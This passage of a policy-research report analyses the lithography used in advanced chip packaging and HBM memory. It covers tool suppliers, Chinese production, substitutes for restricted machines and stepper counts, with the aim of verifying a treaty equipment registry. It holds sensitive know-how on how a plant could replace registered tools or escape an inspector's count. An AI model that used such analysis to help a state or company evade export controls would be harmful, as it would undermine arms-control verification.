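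The holes are narrow for packaging but wide for lithography. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, gives 5 micrometres as the standard diameter in its article *HBM* and expects the next generation to shrink to 3 or less. *Patterning of 1µm Critical Dimension Through Silicon Via* (Sundaram, Kang and Rao, 2024) reports that an i-line stepper patterned vias only 1 micrometre wide. This doesn't establish which machines HBM producers use, but it means they have no optical reason to use anything better than i-line.

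The finished wafer moves to a packaging line, where the manufacturer prints and plates the front-side microbumps, as a foundry does on a processor wafer. The thick resist acts as a mould for the pillars, so straight, vertical walls matter more than fine resolution. An ordinary i-line packaging stepper can print features far smaller than a microbump.

Next, the manufacturer glues the wafer face down to a carrier and grinds the back until it can expose the copper. An and Zhao (2026) report in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* that HBM dies end up about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. If the comparison is with a full 775-micrometre wafer, that is about 31 micrometres. A wafer this thin would warp on its own, so it stays on the carrier while the manufacturer prints and plates the back-side bumps. SK hynix trims the wafer's edge before bonding,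 because grinding would otherwise leave a sharp rim that could crack during this last round of lithography and plating.

Stacking the dies needs no lithography. SK hynix saws the DRAM wafer into dies and places them layer by layer on the base wafer, which has bumps for connecting to the interposer. It then moulds resin around the stacks, removes the carrier, grinds the assembly to its final height and saws it into individual stacks.

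| Step | Pattern | Kind of lithography | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM transistors, cells and wiring | Dozens of fine layers | Front-end | Memory fab |
| Base-die circuits | Dozens of layers | Front-end | Memory fab or logic foundry |
| Through-silicon vias | Holes about 3–5 µm wide | Packaging-stage | Memory fab, before the wiring |
| Front-side microbumps | Openings in thick resist | Packaging-stage | Packaging line |
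| Thinning and via reveal | None | None | Packaging line |
| Back-side bumps | Openings on a thinned wafer | Packaging-stage | Packaging line |
| Stacking, moulding and sawing | None | None | Packaging line |

The via exposure is hard for a registry to classify because it is packaging-stage work done inside a front-end fab. How a company organises the work does not settle whether it counts as packaging or wafer fabrication. In 2023 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that SK hynix's wafer-level packaging group was responsible for developing and mass-producing the vias and managing their yield, but the company's own process description places the work in wafer fabrication.

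Packaging companies can do the later steps without making the vias. Amkor's *Through Silicon Via (TSV) Wafer Finishing & Flip Chip Placement* (2018) describes a service that thins wafers arriving with blind vias and adds the back-side metal, but it explicitly excludes forming the vias in foundry wafers. With a via-last process, the lithography for the vias could also move to the packaging company. *Overlay performance of through silicon via last lithography for 3D packaging*, by Flack and Slabbekoorn, describes how a stepper can align new vias to targets embedded in the wafer. A treaty definition based on the printed layer would cover that stepper in either a foundry or a packaging plant.

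### The dimensions of current HBM

The newest generation in volume production is HBM4. Samsung (2026) announced mass production in February. By August, SK hynix was mass-producing 12-high stacks for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's new accelerator, and customers were qualifying its 16-high version, according to Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026). The industry standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies and sets a nominal thickness of 775 micrometres for the two tallest, as TrendForce (2025) reported. A 16-high stack contains 17 dies including the base, so each die and the gap next to it can average only about 46 micrometres together.

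SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 through-silicon vias and 16,148 base microbumps, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk at a chip conference.

Published figures for the bump pitch differ. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the pitch of the vias at about 40 micrometres, while Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives 10 micrometres for HBM4's pads. But SK hynix said at the conference that its current joining process cannot go below 18 micrometres, so 10 is unlikely to be right for its product, and a pitch between 18 and 40 seems more plausible. The difference hardly affects the choice of lithography tool, since even a 10-micrometre pitch leaves room for openings about 5 micrometres wide.

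The base die has changed more. Through HBM3E, the previous generation, it was made in the same kind of DRAM process as the dies above it. For HBM4, Samsung makes it in a 4-nanometre logic process, SK hynix uses TSMC's 12-nanometre-class process, and Micron makes it in-house, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that some makers may move to TSMC's 5- or 3-nanometre-class processes for HBM4E. Those processes need EUV, so the base die is becoming more dependent on machines that even the narrow registry lists.

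### Finding out how much DRAM becomes HBM

A front-end registry would cover the scanners that make HBM's DRAM dies but would not distinguish them from the scanners that make other memory. In *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis*, TechInsights expects SK hynix's newest EUV-based process to serve HBM, graphics memory and mobile memory. The next generation of scanners will probably be shared too, because ASML (2026) announced that Samsung plans to use High NA EUV, a version with a wider aperture, for future DRAM in general.

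Suppose a fab processes 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and raises the share going into HBM from 20 to 40 percent. The number of front-end scanners need not change. If each HBM wafer needs three packaging-stage exposures, the monthly total of those exposures rises from 60,000 to 120,000. A stepper that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs for 600 hours a month can make 60,000 exposures, so the fab could double its HBM output with one more stepper, or two if thick resist halves the speed. These rates are illustrative, but an inspector could easily miss one or two extra steppers.

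A fab might also use the extra stepper for something other than HBM. DRAM fabs can use i-line machines for coarse layers of ordinary memory, and bumps and redistribution layers are also found outside HBM. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball report that Samsung's new LPDDR6 memory for mobile devices has a redistribution layer. To estimate the HBM share from steppers, inspectors would need to know which layers each machine exposed, and if they had production records that detailed, they could get the share directly from those.

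The tools that make and reveal the vias are more informative. Patel and colleagues explain that a manufacturer converts ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM mainly by adding via etchers, deposition and plating tools, grinders, temporary bonders that attach carriers, and more bumping capacity. They call via tooling the main bottleneck to converting capacity, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of via capacity. Their list of added tools doesn't include lithography, which is weak evidence by itself but consistent with the small number of exposures.

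Via capacity is still an imperfect measure. SK hynix also describes a product that uses vias to stack memory directly on an ordinary package substrate, and image sensors contain vias. The top die of an HBM stack has none, so a count of DRAM wafers with vias would miss one of the twelve DRAM dies in a 12-high stack.

The bonders that place one die on another are used closer to the final product. Hanmi, a Korean company, had a near monopoly on bonders for HBM. In April 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's fabs during a dispute over SK hynix's orders to a competitor. Patel and colleagues estimated that within months, if not weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. Bonders it had ordered from another supplier, ASMPT, did not work for its 12-high HBM3E. This is much better evidence of a bottleneck than there is for HBM steppers, though Hanmi may not keep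 its near monopoly because competitors are now improving their bonders.

| What inspectors count | How well it separates HBM from other DRAM | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end scanners | Poorly | The same machines print all kinds of DRAM |
| Via and bump steppers | Poorly | Few machines, with many other uses |
| Via etchers and plating tools | Fairly well | Other stacked chips and image sensors use vias |
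| HBM bonders | Well | Output per machine depends on the joining method |
| Base dies | Very well for HBM4 | Some never become working stacks |
| Finished stacks | Directly | Inspectors need access to the plant |

At a declared plant, inspectors could count stacks. SK hynix tests each stack before shipping it, so it should have records they could use. They could check the count against the supply of base dies, since every stack contains exactly one. SK hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so the number TSMC delivers limits how many HBM4 stacks SK hynix can make. Tool sales matter more for finding an undeclared plant, and a combined order for via etchers and HBM bonders would be more suspicious than an order for i-line steppers.

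### How hybrid bonding changes the lithography

Hybrid bonding joins dies without bumps. The manufacturer forms copper pads set in silicon dioxide on the facing surfaces, polishes those surfaces extremely flat and places one die on the other at room temperature. Heating the stack above 200 degrees Celsius then bonds oxide to oxide and copper to copper. Without the gaps that bumps leave, a stack has room for more or thicker dies, and SK hynix presents the method as the route to stacks of at least 20.

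HBM4 was expected to need hybrid bonding because the previous height limit of 720 micrometres was too low for sixteen dies joined by bumps. Raising the limit to 775 micrometres let manufacturers keep using bumps. Semiconductor Engineering now expects mass adoption of hybrid bonding with HBM5, around the end of the decade. Testing is one obstacle because a probe can damage a pad or leave particles on a surface that has to be perfectly clean. SK hynix has verified a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack, Wccftech reports, but did not disclose the yield. Samsung claims to have secured the technology and used it to cut thermal resistance by 20 percent, according to Im and Jeong (2026).

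For lithography, the change is from tall pillars to flat pads. The manufacturer can make the pads with a damascene process like the one for interposer wiring, so it no longer needs an image that stays sharp through tens of micrometres of resist. Overlay becomes more important, because any small error in where the lithography tool prints a pad combines with any small error in where the bonder places the die.

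The overlay required depends on the pitch. At 18 micrometres, pads might be 9 micrometres wide, and a total error of 1 micrometre would still leave almost nine-tenths of their width in contact. Research on bonding whole wafers together requires much tighter overlay. EV Group (2026) lists work with Applied Materials at a pitch of 300 nanometres and an overlay of 50 nanometres. Pads at that pitch would be roughly 150 nanometres wide. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports that ASML's XT:260 can align layers to within 40 nanometres, but its resolution of 400 nanometres is too coarse to print such pads. Printing them would require a KrF or ArF scanner, which the wide registry covers.

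HBM probably won't need pads that small any time soon. Patel and colleagues write that it doesn't require the connection density hybrid bonding offers, and that manufacturers are exploring how far they can relax the pad spacing to make bonding easier. At those dimensions i-line tools would remain adequate, and the hard steps would be polishing and placement. ASML may also be interested in placement. Hsiao (2026) reports in *ASML patents point to a hybrid bonder* that patent filings suggest the company is developing a machine that bonds individual dies to wafers.

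A larger change would be to put the memory directly on the processor. Samsung calls its version zHBM and plans to build it by hybrid-bonding whole wafers, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This design removes the interposer between processor and memory, along with the lithography needed to print the interposer's wiring. zHBM is still only on Samsung's roadmap, but a registry based on interposer steppers could miss accelerators built this way.

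### Chinese HBM and the steps that hold it back

In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of global HBM revenue, Samsung had 33 percent and Micron had 18 percent, according to figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. China's main contender is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

CXMT can make HBM, but most of its stacks are defective. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (September 2026), a Russian report based on the Korean newspaper Chosun, put the initial yield of its 8-high HBM3 at 25 to 30 percent. About 70 percent of those stacks passed final testing, which left 18 to 21 good ones per hundred. Reuters later reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E at yields of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. One of its sources said the samples performed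 more like SK hynix's older HBM3. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon are evaluating the samples and could use the memory in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

The account based on Chosun says the main difficulty is joining the DRAM dies, not the dies themselves, and points especially to the roughly 3,000 vias in each chip. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a Turkish account of the same report, adds that CXMT struggles to place the layers accurately and connect them. These claims come from unnamed sources and don't specify which step of making the vias fails. The problem seems more likely to be in etching, lining or filling the holes. Patterning is an unlikely cause because i-line tools easily print holes of this size.

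Small failure rates compound in a stack. If each join between dies succeeds 99 percent of the time, all eight joins in a stack succeed 92 percent of the time. An overall yield of 27 percent would correspond to a success rate of about 85 percent per join if joining were the only source of loss. Other steps also cause losses, so CXMT's true success rate per join is presumably higher, but compounding explains how a company that makes good DRAM can produce so few good stacks.

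Huawei has a second supply effort. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) as making HBM wafers for Huawei and SJ Semiconductor as packaging them, at research scale. Huawei now ships accelerators with what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese maker has reached volume production.

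Patel and colleagues had also expected CXMT's via capacity to match Micron's by the end of 2025. If CXMT did install that much equipment, its capacity far exceeded its usable output, and an inspector who counted via etchers would have greatly overestimated its HBM supply. CXMT had stockpiled tools in case export controls tightened, so its equipment purchases may have been an especially poor guide to production.

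Poor yields don't necessarily stop HBM production. Reuters' sources say that CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Low yields also make HBM production more visible at the front end, because each good stack requires more DRAM dies. If every failed stack wastes all its dies, an 8-high stack uses 40 dies per good stack at 20 percent yield, compared with about 11 at 70 percent. Even the narrow registry would include the immersion scanners that print those extra dies, but CXMT makes so much ordinary DRAM that the extra scanner time would be hard to attribute to HBM.

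## Who makes packaging lithography tools, and what can replace them

By Raaijmakers' count, about ten companies offered lithography systems for advanced packaging in 2025, while only one company sells EUV scanners. A plant that can't get an i-line stepper can often print the same layer with a direct imaging machine, a mask aligner or a second-hand stepper from an old chip fab. Most of these substitutes are too coarse for the fine wiring of silicon interposers and bridges, but the second-hand stepper may be good enough.

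### ASML's scanner and its competitors

For many years ASML left packaging lithography to Canon of Japan and to Veeco and Onto Innovation of the United States. Its XT:260 scanner is its first serious attempt at the market. Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D chip packaging* reports that ASML announced the first shipment in its third-quarter 2025 results.

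The machine's main advantage is speed in thick resist. ASML says it processes 270 wafers an hour at a dose of 340 millijoules of light per square centimetre of resist. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so each wafer takes about 240 joules. At 270 wafers an hour, the wafers must receive an average of 18 watts of i-line light, and the peak must be higher because the machine can't expose while it moves between fields. A mercury lamp emits much more than that, but filters and lenses absorb most of it, which is probably why ASML stresses the machine's high-transmission optics. The machine also has two wafer stages, so it can align one wafer while it exposes another.

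ASML claims that its XT:260 is up to four times as productive as existing machines, but doesn't say which ones. Tom's Hardware guesses that the comparison is with Canon's FPA-5520iV. If the XT:260 is four times as productive, the older machine processes about 68 wafers an hour at the same dose. Four older steppers could then do the work of one XT:260, though they would need more floor space and labour. For layers that both machines can print, the XT:260 saves money, and a government that couldn't buy one could use older steppers with little loss except convenience.

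Its accuracy is harder to match. Tom's Hardware reports an overlay of 35 nanometres and a depth of focus of 11 micrometres for lines 1 micrometre wide. That depth is about twice the λ/NA² estimate at the machine's lowest numerical aperture, because lines much wider than the resolution limit stay printable further out of focus.

Other machines are better than the XT:260 for some layers. The XT:260 accepts wafers with up to 1 millimetre of warp, while Veeco's AP300, a stepper launched in 2004, accepts up to 7 millimetres, according to 3D InCites. Foundries and packaging companies use the AP300 for through-silicon vias, silicon interposers, copper pillars and fan-out packages, in which the wiring spreads beyond the edges of a chip embedded in resin. With one option, Canon's FPA-5520iV exposes 52 by 68 millimetres at once, slightly more than the XT:260, but it can't print such fine lines. Onto's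 JetStep machines compete mainly on large panels.

Older front-end machines also compete with purpose-built packaging tools. According to Tom's Hardware, manufacturers have widely used ASML's PAS 5500 i-line steppers for CoWoS and fan-out packaging. ASML built these machines in the 1990s and 2000s to print chips. Engineers at TSMC and Intel already know how to get good yields from front-end equipment, but it costs more to run than packaging requires, and the PAS 5500 has a smaller field than newer packaging machines. Because a PAS 5500 looks the same whether it prints power chips or interposers, a registry office would have to ask the owner which it prints.

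### Printing without a mask

A direct imaging machine receives its pattern from a computer. An array of tiny mirrors or a similar device switches many beams of light on and off while the wafer or panel moves underneath. The speed therefore depends partly on how fast the machine can process data. If pixels are half a micrometre across, a 300-millimetre wafer has about 280 billion of them, so writing it in one minute takes nearly 5 billion pixels a second. If they are a tenth of a micrometre across, there are 25 times as many, and a wafer takes 25 minutes at the same data rate.

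Manufacturers have chosen resolutions that keep their machines acceptably fast. Tom's Hardware reports that LG's 1.5-micrometre machine competes with other makers' 1-, 3- and 5-micrometre machines. KLA, Screen, Limata and ORC lead the market, which has about a dozen manufacturers, from Germany, France, Switzerland, Japan and China. According to TechPowerUp, Nikon has announced a 1-micrometre machine for panels, planned for its fiscal year 2026. EV Group claims that its LITHOSCALE XT has up to five times the throughput of its previous model.

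The most detailed prices come from Circuit Fabology Microelectronics Equipment (CFMEE), a Chinese company in Hefei that has filed a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing. *業務*, the prospectus's business section, gives guide prices of 10 to 25 million yuan (about $1.4 million to $3.5 million) for CFMEE's wafer-level packaging machines and 7 to 10 million yuan (about $1 million to $1.4 million) for its panel machines.

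CFMEE sold 142 semiconductor machines from 2023 to 2025, but most can't have been wafer-level packaging tools. The average price in 2025 was 3.8 million yuan, well below the price of the cheapest wafer-level packaging machine. At most 19 of the 61 machines sold that year could have been wafer-level packaging tools, even if the rest sold for 1 million yuan each, the lowest price on the list.

Worldwide sales of direct-writing equipment for advanced packaging are also small. *行業概覽*, the prospectus's industry overview, estimates them at about 200 million yuan in 2024, enough to buy 8 to 29 machines at CFMEE's prices. The overview draws on a report that CFMEE commissioned from a consultancy. Packaging companies' total capital spending that year was about 82 billion yuan. The overview describes the technology as at an early stage in packaging, with companies still validating machines on some production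 lines. It forecasts that sales will grow to 3.1 billion yuan by 2030, but that forecast deserves some scepticism because the prospectus was written to sell shares. The prospectus is also inconsistent about customer numbers, with 16 in advanced packaging in the business section but nine in *概要*, the summary.

Direct imaging is far better established in circuit boards. CFMEE sold 378 machines and automated lines for circuit boards in 2024 and estimates its share of that market at 15 percent by revenue. If its rivals' machines cost about the same, manufacturers bought around 2,500 in total that year. Most of these machines print lines too coarse for an interposer, but their makers could build more packaging machines if governments or companies wanted them. CFMEE's main plant built 581 machines of all kinds in 2025. The company says it needs few large specialised machines for production because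 the work is mostly precision assembly, calibration and testing. A custom semiconductor machine takes 24 to 40 weeks to build.

### Panel steppers and mask aligners

Panel steppers expose large rectangular boards, mostly the organic substrates under finished chips. The Japanese company Ushio claims 90 percent of the world market for its UX-5 series in this role, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Ushio to Step up Line With New 1.5μm Stepper*. Ushio plans to launch the UX-59113 in 2026, a stepper meant to print 1.5-micrometre lines over a field at least 100 millimetres square.

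A 90 percent share would make Ushio the most dominant supplier in packaging lithography. But the substrates also go into PCs, phones and tablets, and direct imaging is an alternative for many of these substrates. CFMEE sells a machine for substrates with lines as narrow as 4 micrometres. TrendForce's *China Breaks Into Panel-level Packaging* (2026) reports that CFMEE has also completed technical qualification of a direct-writing machine for panels of 510 by 515 millimetres and won orders for it. So even a strict embargo by Ushio probably wouldn't stop a determined state from making substrates.

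The main makers of mask aligners are SÜSS MicroTec in Germany and EV Group in Austria, and customers also use the machines to make sensors, LEDs and power chips. An aligner has no lens to refocus the image, so the light spreads in the gap between mask and resist. The narrowest line it can print is roughly

b = 1.5 × √(λ × (g + t/2))

where λ is the wavelength, g the gap and t the thickness of the resist. With i-line light, a gap of 20 micrometres and resist 5 micrometres thick, the limit is about 4.3 micrometres. With resist 50 micrometres thick it rises only to about 6, which is ample for large solder bumps. Pressing the mask directly onto a thin resist brings the limit below 1 micrometre, but contact damages the mask and the resist.

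An aligner also prints the whole wafer at once, so it can't correct for local distortion. If processing has stretched the wafer by 10 parts per million, a pattern centred on the wafer will be off by 1.5 micrometres at the edge. A stepper can adjust its position at every field.

### What the inventory looks like

| Class | Makers | Finest lines | Area printed | Other uses | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
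| Packaging i-line steppers and scanners | ASML, Canon, Veeco, Onto, AMIES | 0.4 µm (ASML), 0.8 µm (Canon) | Up to about 52 × 68 mm per exposure | Image sensors, displays, photonics | Over 500 from AMIES, possibly including other steppers |
| Mask aligners | SÜSS MicroTec, EV Group | About 4 µm without contact | Whole wafer | Sensors, LEDs, power chips | Unknown |
| Panel steppers | Ushio, Onto | 1.5 µm (Ushio, planned) | At least 100 × 100 mm per exposure (Ushio, planned) | Substrates for PCs and phones | Unknown |
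| Direct imaging | KLA, Screen, ORC, Limata, EV Group, LG, CFMEE | 1–5 µm | Whole wafer or panel | Circuit boards, displays | About 8–29 for packaging in 2024, far more for circuit boards |
| Reused front-end i-line steppers | ASML, Canon, Nikon | About 0.35 µm | Up to one standard field per exposure | Older chips, sensors, power chips | Unknown |

These unknowns make it hard to estimate how much work a registry would be, though commercial data could fill part of the gap. TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) describes a dataset that TechInsights compiles from company reports and direct contact with suppliers. The dataset covers shipments by type of lithography, including i-line, but the categories follow the light source, so an i-line machine for interposers and one for power chips would count in the same total. A registry office would still have to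 ask manufacturers where each machine went.

Price information is also incomplete. ASML's product page lists no price for the XT:260. CFMEE's industry overview puts most mask-based lithography machines between 50 million and 3 billion yuan, but that range mainly covers chipmaking tools, and an old stepper or a mask aligner can cost far less.

### AMIES and its 500 steppers

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading state-owned lithography company, spun off its packaging equipment business into AMIES in February 2025. AMIES claims 35 percent of the world market for advanced packaging lithography and about 90 percent of China's, and it announced the shipment of its 500th stepper in August 2025, according to TrendForce's *AMIES Rises in China's Lithography Push, Reportedly Capturing 90% of Domestic Market* (2025).

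The two shares are AMIES's own figures, reported by the South China Morning Post, which gives no year for them and doesn't say whether they measure revenue or machines sold. If AMIES sold only in China, China would have to account for about 39 percent of the world market for both shares to be right, since 90 percent of 39 is 35. That is plausible for a country with four of the ten largest packaging companies by revenue.

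Independent data weaken the claims. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed company revenues collected by TechInsights and found that China's share of lithography tools for advanced packaging fell by 2 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. CSET doesn't give the level in either year, so a 35 percent share is still possible. But the fall makes it unlikely that AMIES and its predecessor were gaining world market share from foreign companies over that period.

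The figures may differ because AMIES is counting machines. If its machines are cheaper than foreign ones, its share of revenue would be lower than its share of machines. AMIES might instead define advanced packaging more narrowly than CSET does, or be describing 2025, after CSET's data end. CSET's data also depend on companies reporting their own revenue, supplemented by modelling. A registry office shouldn't rely on either AMIES percentage until the company says what it measured.

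The count of 500 is more useful, but SMEE must have built nearly all of those machines, because AMIES had existed for only six months when it announced the number. They may not all be packaging tools, since AMIES also makes lithography machines for compound semiconductors, materials such as gallium nitride used in power and radio chips. TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the company shipped its first in-house 350-nanometre stepper, the AST6200, for power devices, radio components and micro-LEDs. That machine shipped too late to be counted in the 500, but the total could include earlier machines for similar customers.

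Dividing AMIES's 500 machines by its 35 percent market share gives a crude estimate of about 1,400 packaging steppers worldwide. This assumes that every AMIES machine is a packaging stepper and that the company's share by number of machines has been constant since the market began. The true number is higher if its share used to be smaller, and lower if many of the 500 machines are for other uses. The low thousands seems a reasonable planning figure, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

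For a treaty, the fact that a Chinese supplier has already delivered hundreds of machines matters more than its exact market share. Even if AMIES exaggerated its world share twofold, China could probably equip many packaging lines without Canon or ASML. The main uncertainty is whether AMIES could keep building steppers without imported parts. The market shares and shipment count don't show where it gets its lenses, lamps and wafer stages.

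### How SJ Semiconductor prints its interposers

SJ Semiconductor's case is the best available test of whether cutting off foreign tools would stop a packaging company's production. The United States put the company on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, so suppliers need a US Commerce Department licence to sell it goods covered by American export rules. The company nevertheless reports making its large stitched interposers in volume.

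SJ Semiconductor's other techniques also require capable lithography. The company says it mass-produces 12-micrometre-wide microbumps at a 20-micrometre pitch and is making trial batches of polymer interposers with 2-micrometre lines in up to six metal layers. For hybrid bonding, it has verified a process with three or more layers of submicron copper wiring, but it hasn't reported volume production. In May and June 2026 it started building two plants with planned budgets of 9.8 billion and about 10 billion yuan, so its managers evidently expect they can equip them.

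The company's description of its core technologies and development projects doesn't name a lithography machine or its maker. But the company stitches both its silicon and its polymer interposers from several masks, which rules out direct imaging for those layers, so it probably uses steppers or scanners. For hybrid bonding, the most likely candidates are a front-end i-line machine or a KrF scanner, since most packaging machines can't print the submicron wiring.

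SJ Semiconductor also appears to still depend partly on foreign suppliers. It buys and sells in dollars, yen and euros as well as yuan. It warns that production could suffer if its suppliers can't continue to obtain American licences and local replacements arrive late, which suggests that some suppliers have obtained licences. Whether the licence rule covers a stepper from Japan or the Netherlands depends on how much American content or technology the machine contains.

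SJ Semiconductor is testing Chinese equipment in a programme with a planned budget of 80 million yuan. The programme names machines for grinding and cutting wafers but not lithography tools, which could be because the company already has Chinese steppers or because it hasn't found good enough ones. One project in the programme covers packaging equipment more generally and includes a study of how to replace key technologies that the company considers outside Chinese control.

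SJ Semiconductor probably has a mixture of imported and Chinese lithography tools, with AMIES an obvious candidate to have supplied those for bumps and coarse wiring, though no public evidence confirms this. Almost six years on the Entity List haven't prevented the company from making large interposers. This doesn't show that a complete embargo would also fail, because the company may have relied on licensed imports, on foreign machines outside the American rules or on tools it bought before December 2020.

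### What can replace what, layer by layer

Whether one machine can replace another depends on overlay and depth of focus as well as resolution. The table compares three substitutes for a modern packaging stepper or, for the fine wiring, a KrF scanner. It assumes the buyer cares more about getting working packages than about cost.

| Layer | Direct imaging | Mask aligner | Second-hand front-end i-line stepper |
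|---|---|---|---|
| C4 bumps and tall copper posts | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because the resist is too thick |
| Microbumps | Yes | At wide pitches | Doubtful at full resist thickness |
| Through-silicon vias | Yes | Yes at 10 µm, marginal at 5 µm | Yes |
| Polymer wiring, 2 µm lines | Yes, with wide contact pads | No | Yes, with more seams |
| Bridge wiring, 0.8 µm lines | Not with current packaging machines | No | Yes |
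| Silicon interposer wiring, 0.4 µm lines | Not at useful speed | No | Yes |
| The same wiring, if the lines are 0.2 µm | No | No | No |
| Wiring on large panels | Yes | No | No |

CFMEE gives the overlay of its wafer-level machine as plus or minus 0.6 micrometres, which limits where direct imaging can be a substitute. That error is 5 percent of the width of SJ Semiconductor's 12-micrometre microbumps. For a 2-micrometre wire it is 30 percent, so the designer has to widen the pads around each vertical connection and fit fewer wires between them. For a 0.4-micrometre wire, the error is larger than the wire's width.

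For polymer wiring and panels, direct imaging may be better than mask lithography, because it can adjust to shifted chips and stretched panels and can write a very large interposer without stitching. CFMEE claims in its industry overview that direct imaging is about as productive as mask lithography in packaging. If that were true, its sales would probably not be so small, unless customers are slow to qualify new tools. A plant with a good stepper has little reason to switch, but a government that couldn't buy steppers would have a strong reason to use direct imaging.

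Mask aligners can print C4 bumps and the larger vias, which together make up only a few of the exposures in an interposer. Leaving them out of the registry would do little to help a hidden plant, because it would still need another machine for tight-pitch microbumps and every wiring layer.

The fine wiring on silicon is the hardest layer to print by other means. Direct writing can reach the necessary resolution in principle: CFMEE sells a series of laser writers, mainly for making masks, that print lines narrower than 0.35 micrometres and cost only 7 to 12 million yuan each. But a writer with pixels small enough for 0.4-micrometre lines would be extremely slow on whole wafers. A state could perhaps make prototypes this way, but it would be a poor way to supply a large data centre.

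Second-hand front-end i-line steppers are more practical because they can print 0.4-micrometre lines. Some older models have a field of about 22 by 27 millimetres, so an interposer the size of three standard fields needs at least five exposures per layer and has more seams where lines can fail to meet. This would lower yield, but chipmakers have aligned layers to within a small fraction of a micrometre on such machines for decades. AMIES's 350-nanometre stepper also has about the right resolution, but it is made for compound-semiconductor wafers, which are usually smaller than 300 millimetres, so it may not accept an interposer wafer.

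Lines of 0.2 micrometres would require KrF or ArF light, and China may have a domestic supplier of such tools as well. TrendForce relays a report that SMEE's 600-series machine is in mass production at the 90-nanometre node, which would make 0.2-micrometre wiring easy. But CSET finds that SMEE has only 4 percent of the market even in i-line tools for older chips. A wide front-end registry would list the 600-series machine, because chipmakers normally print the finest layers of a 90-nanometre chip with ArF light, but it would not list the old i-line stepper that could print 0.4-micrometre wiring.

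## How many tools a given accelerator output needs

Packaging lithography for a lot of accelerators takes very few machines. A plant that processes 10,000 interposer wafers a month can print them all with about three older steppers, and the memory for the same accelerators takes about four more. Some of the inputs to these estimates are guesses, and pessimistic guesses raise the interposer figure from three to fourteen.

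### The formula and its terms

tools = (wafers a month × exposures per wafer) / (wafers an hour × 730 × utilisation)

The number of steppers a plant needs is its monthly workload divided by the work one stepper can do in a month, rounded up to a whole number.

| Term | Meaning | Where an inspector would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | Wafers that enter the line, including any that later fail | Production records, checked against deliveries of blank wafers |
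| Exposures per wafer | Times each wafer goes through a lithography machine | The process recipe, checked against the plant's masks |
| Wafers an hour | Speed at the dose of light the resist needs | The supplier's specification, checked by timing a machine |
| 730 | Hours in an average month | 8,760 hours a year divided by 12 |
| Utilisation | Share of those hours spent on production wafers | The machine's own log |

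An exposure here means one pass of the whole wafer through the machine. A stepper may flash its light forty or more times per pass to cover the wafer, but the wafers-per-hour figure already accounts for those flashes. The check against masks should account for stitching, because a plant that stitches each layer from four masks owns four masks per layer instead of one.

Speed is the easiest term to get wrong because it depends heavily on the dose. Canon (2019) specified at least 125 wafers an hour for its high-resolution packaging stepper at 100 millijoules per square centimetre, but only 53 at ten times that dose and with more flashes per wafer. According to *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (Raaijmakers, 2024), an ASML executive told investors in November 2024 that the XT:260 would process 350 wafers an hour. ASML now specifies 270, and a difference in dose could explain the gap. An inspector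 should use the speed at the plant's own dose rather than the highest advertised speed.

### A line that processes 10,000 interposer wafers a month

Suppose each wafer needs ten exposures, so the line needs 100,000 exposures a month. An older stepper that handles 68 wafers an hour, a quarter of the XT:260's speed, and works 80 percent of the time can do 68 × 730 × 0.8 = 39,712 exposures a month. The line therefore needs 2.5 of these steppers, or three in practice. One XT:260 can do 157,680 exposures a month, so it could handle the whole line and be idle for more than a third of its available time.

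At 10,000 wafers a month and 16 packages a wafer, the line could produce 160,000 packages a month before yield loss. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the packaging yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 percent, which would leave at least 152,000 good packages. Yields for CoWoS-L are somewhat lower. The line's 10,000 wafers a month is about a seventh of the CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025.

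The figure of ten exposures has reasonable support. It matches the process Lau and colleagues built, and a cost model described in 3D InCites' *IFTLE 444* (2020) also has three layers of damascene wiring.

The speed of 68 wafers an hour may be slightly low. A rough interpolation between Canon's two figures, at the dose ASML uses for the XT:260, gives 75 to 105 wafers an hour, depending on how many flashes each wafer needs.

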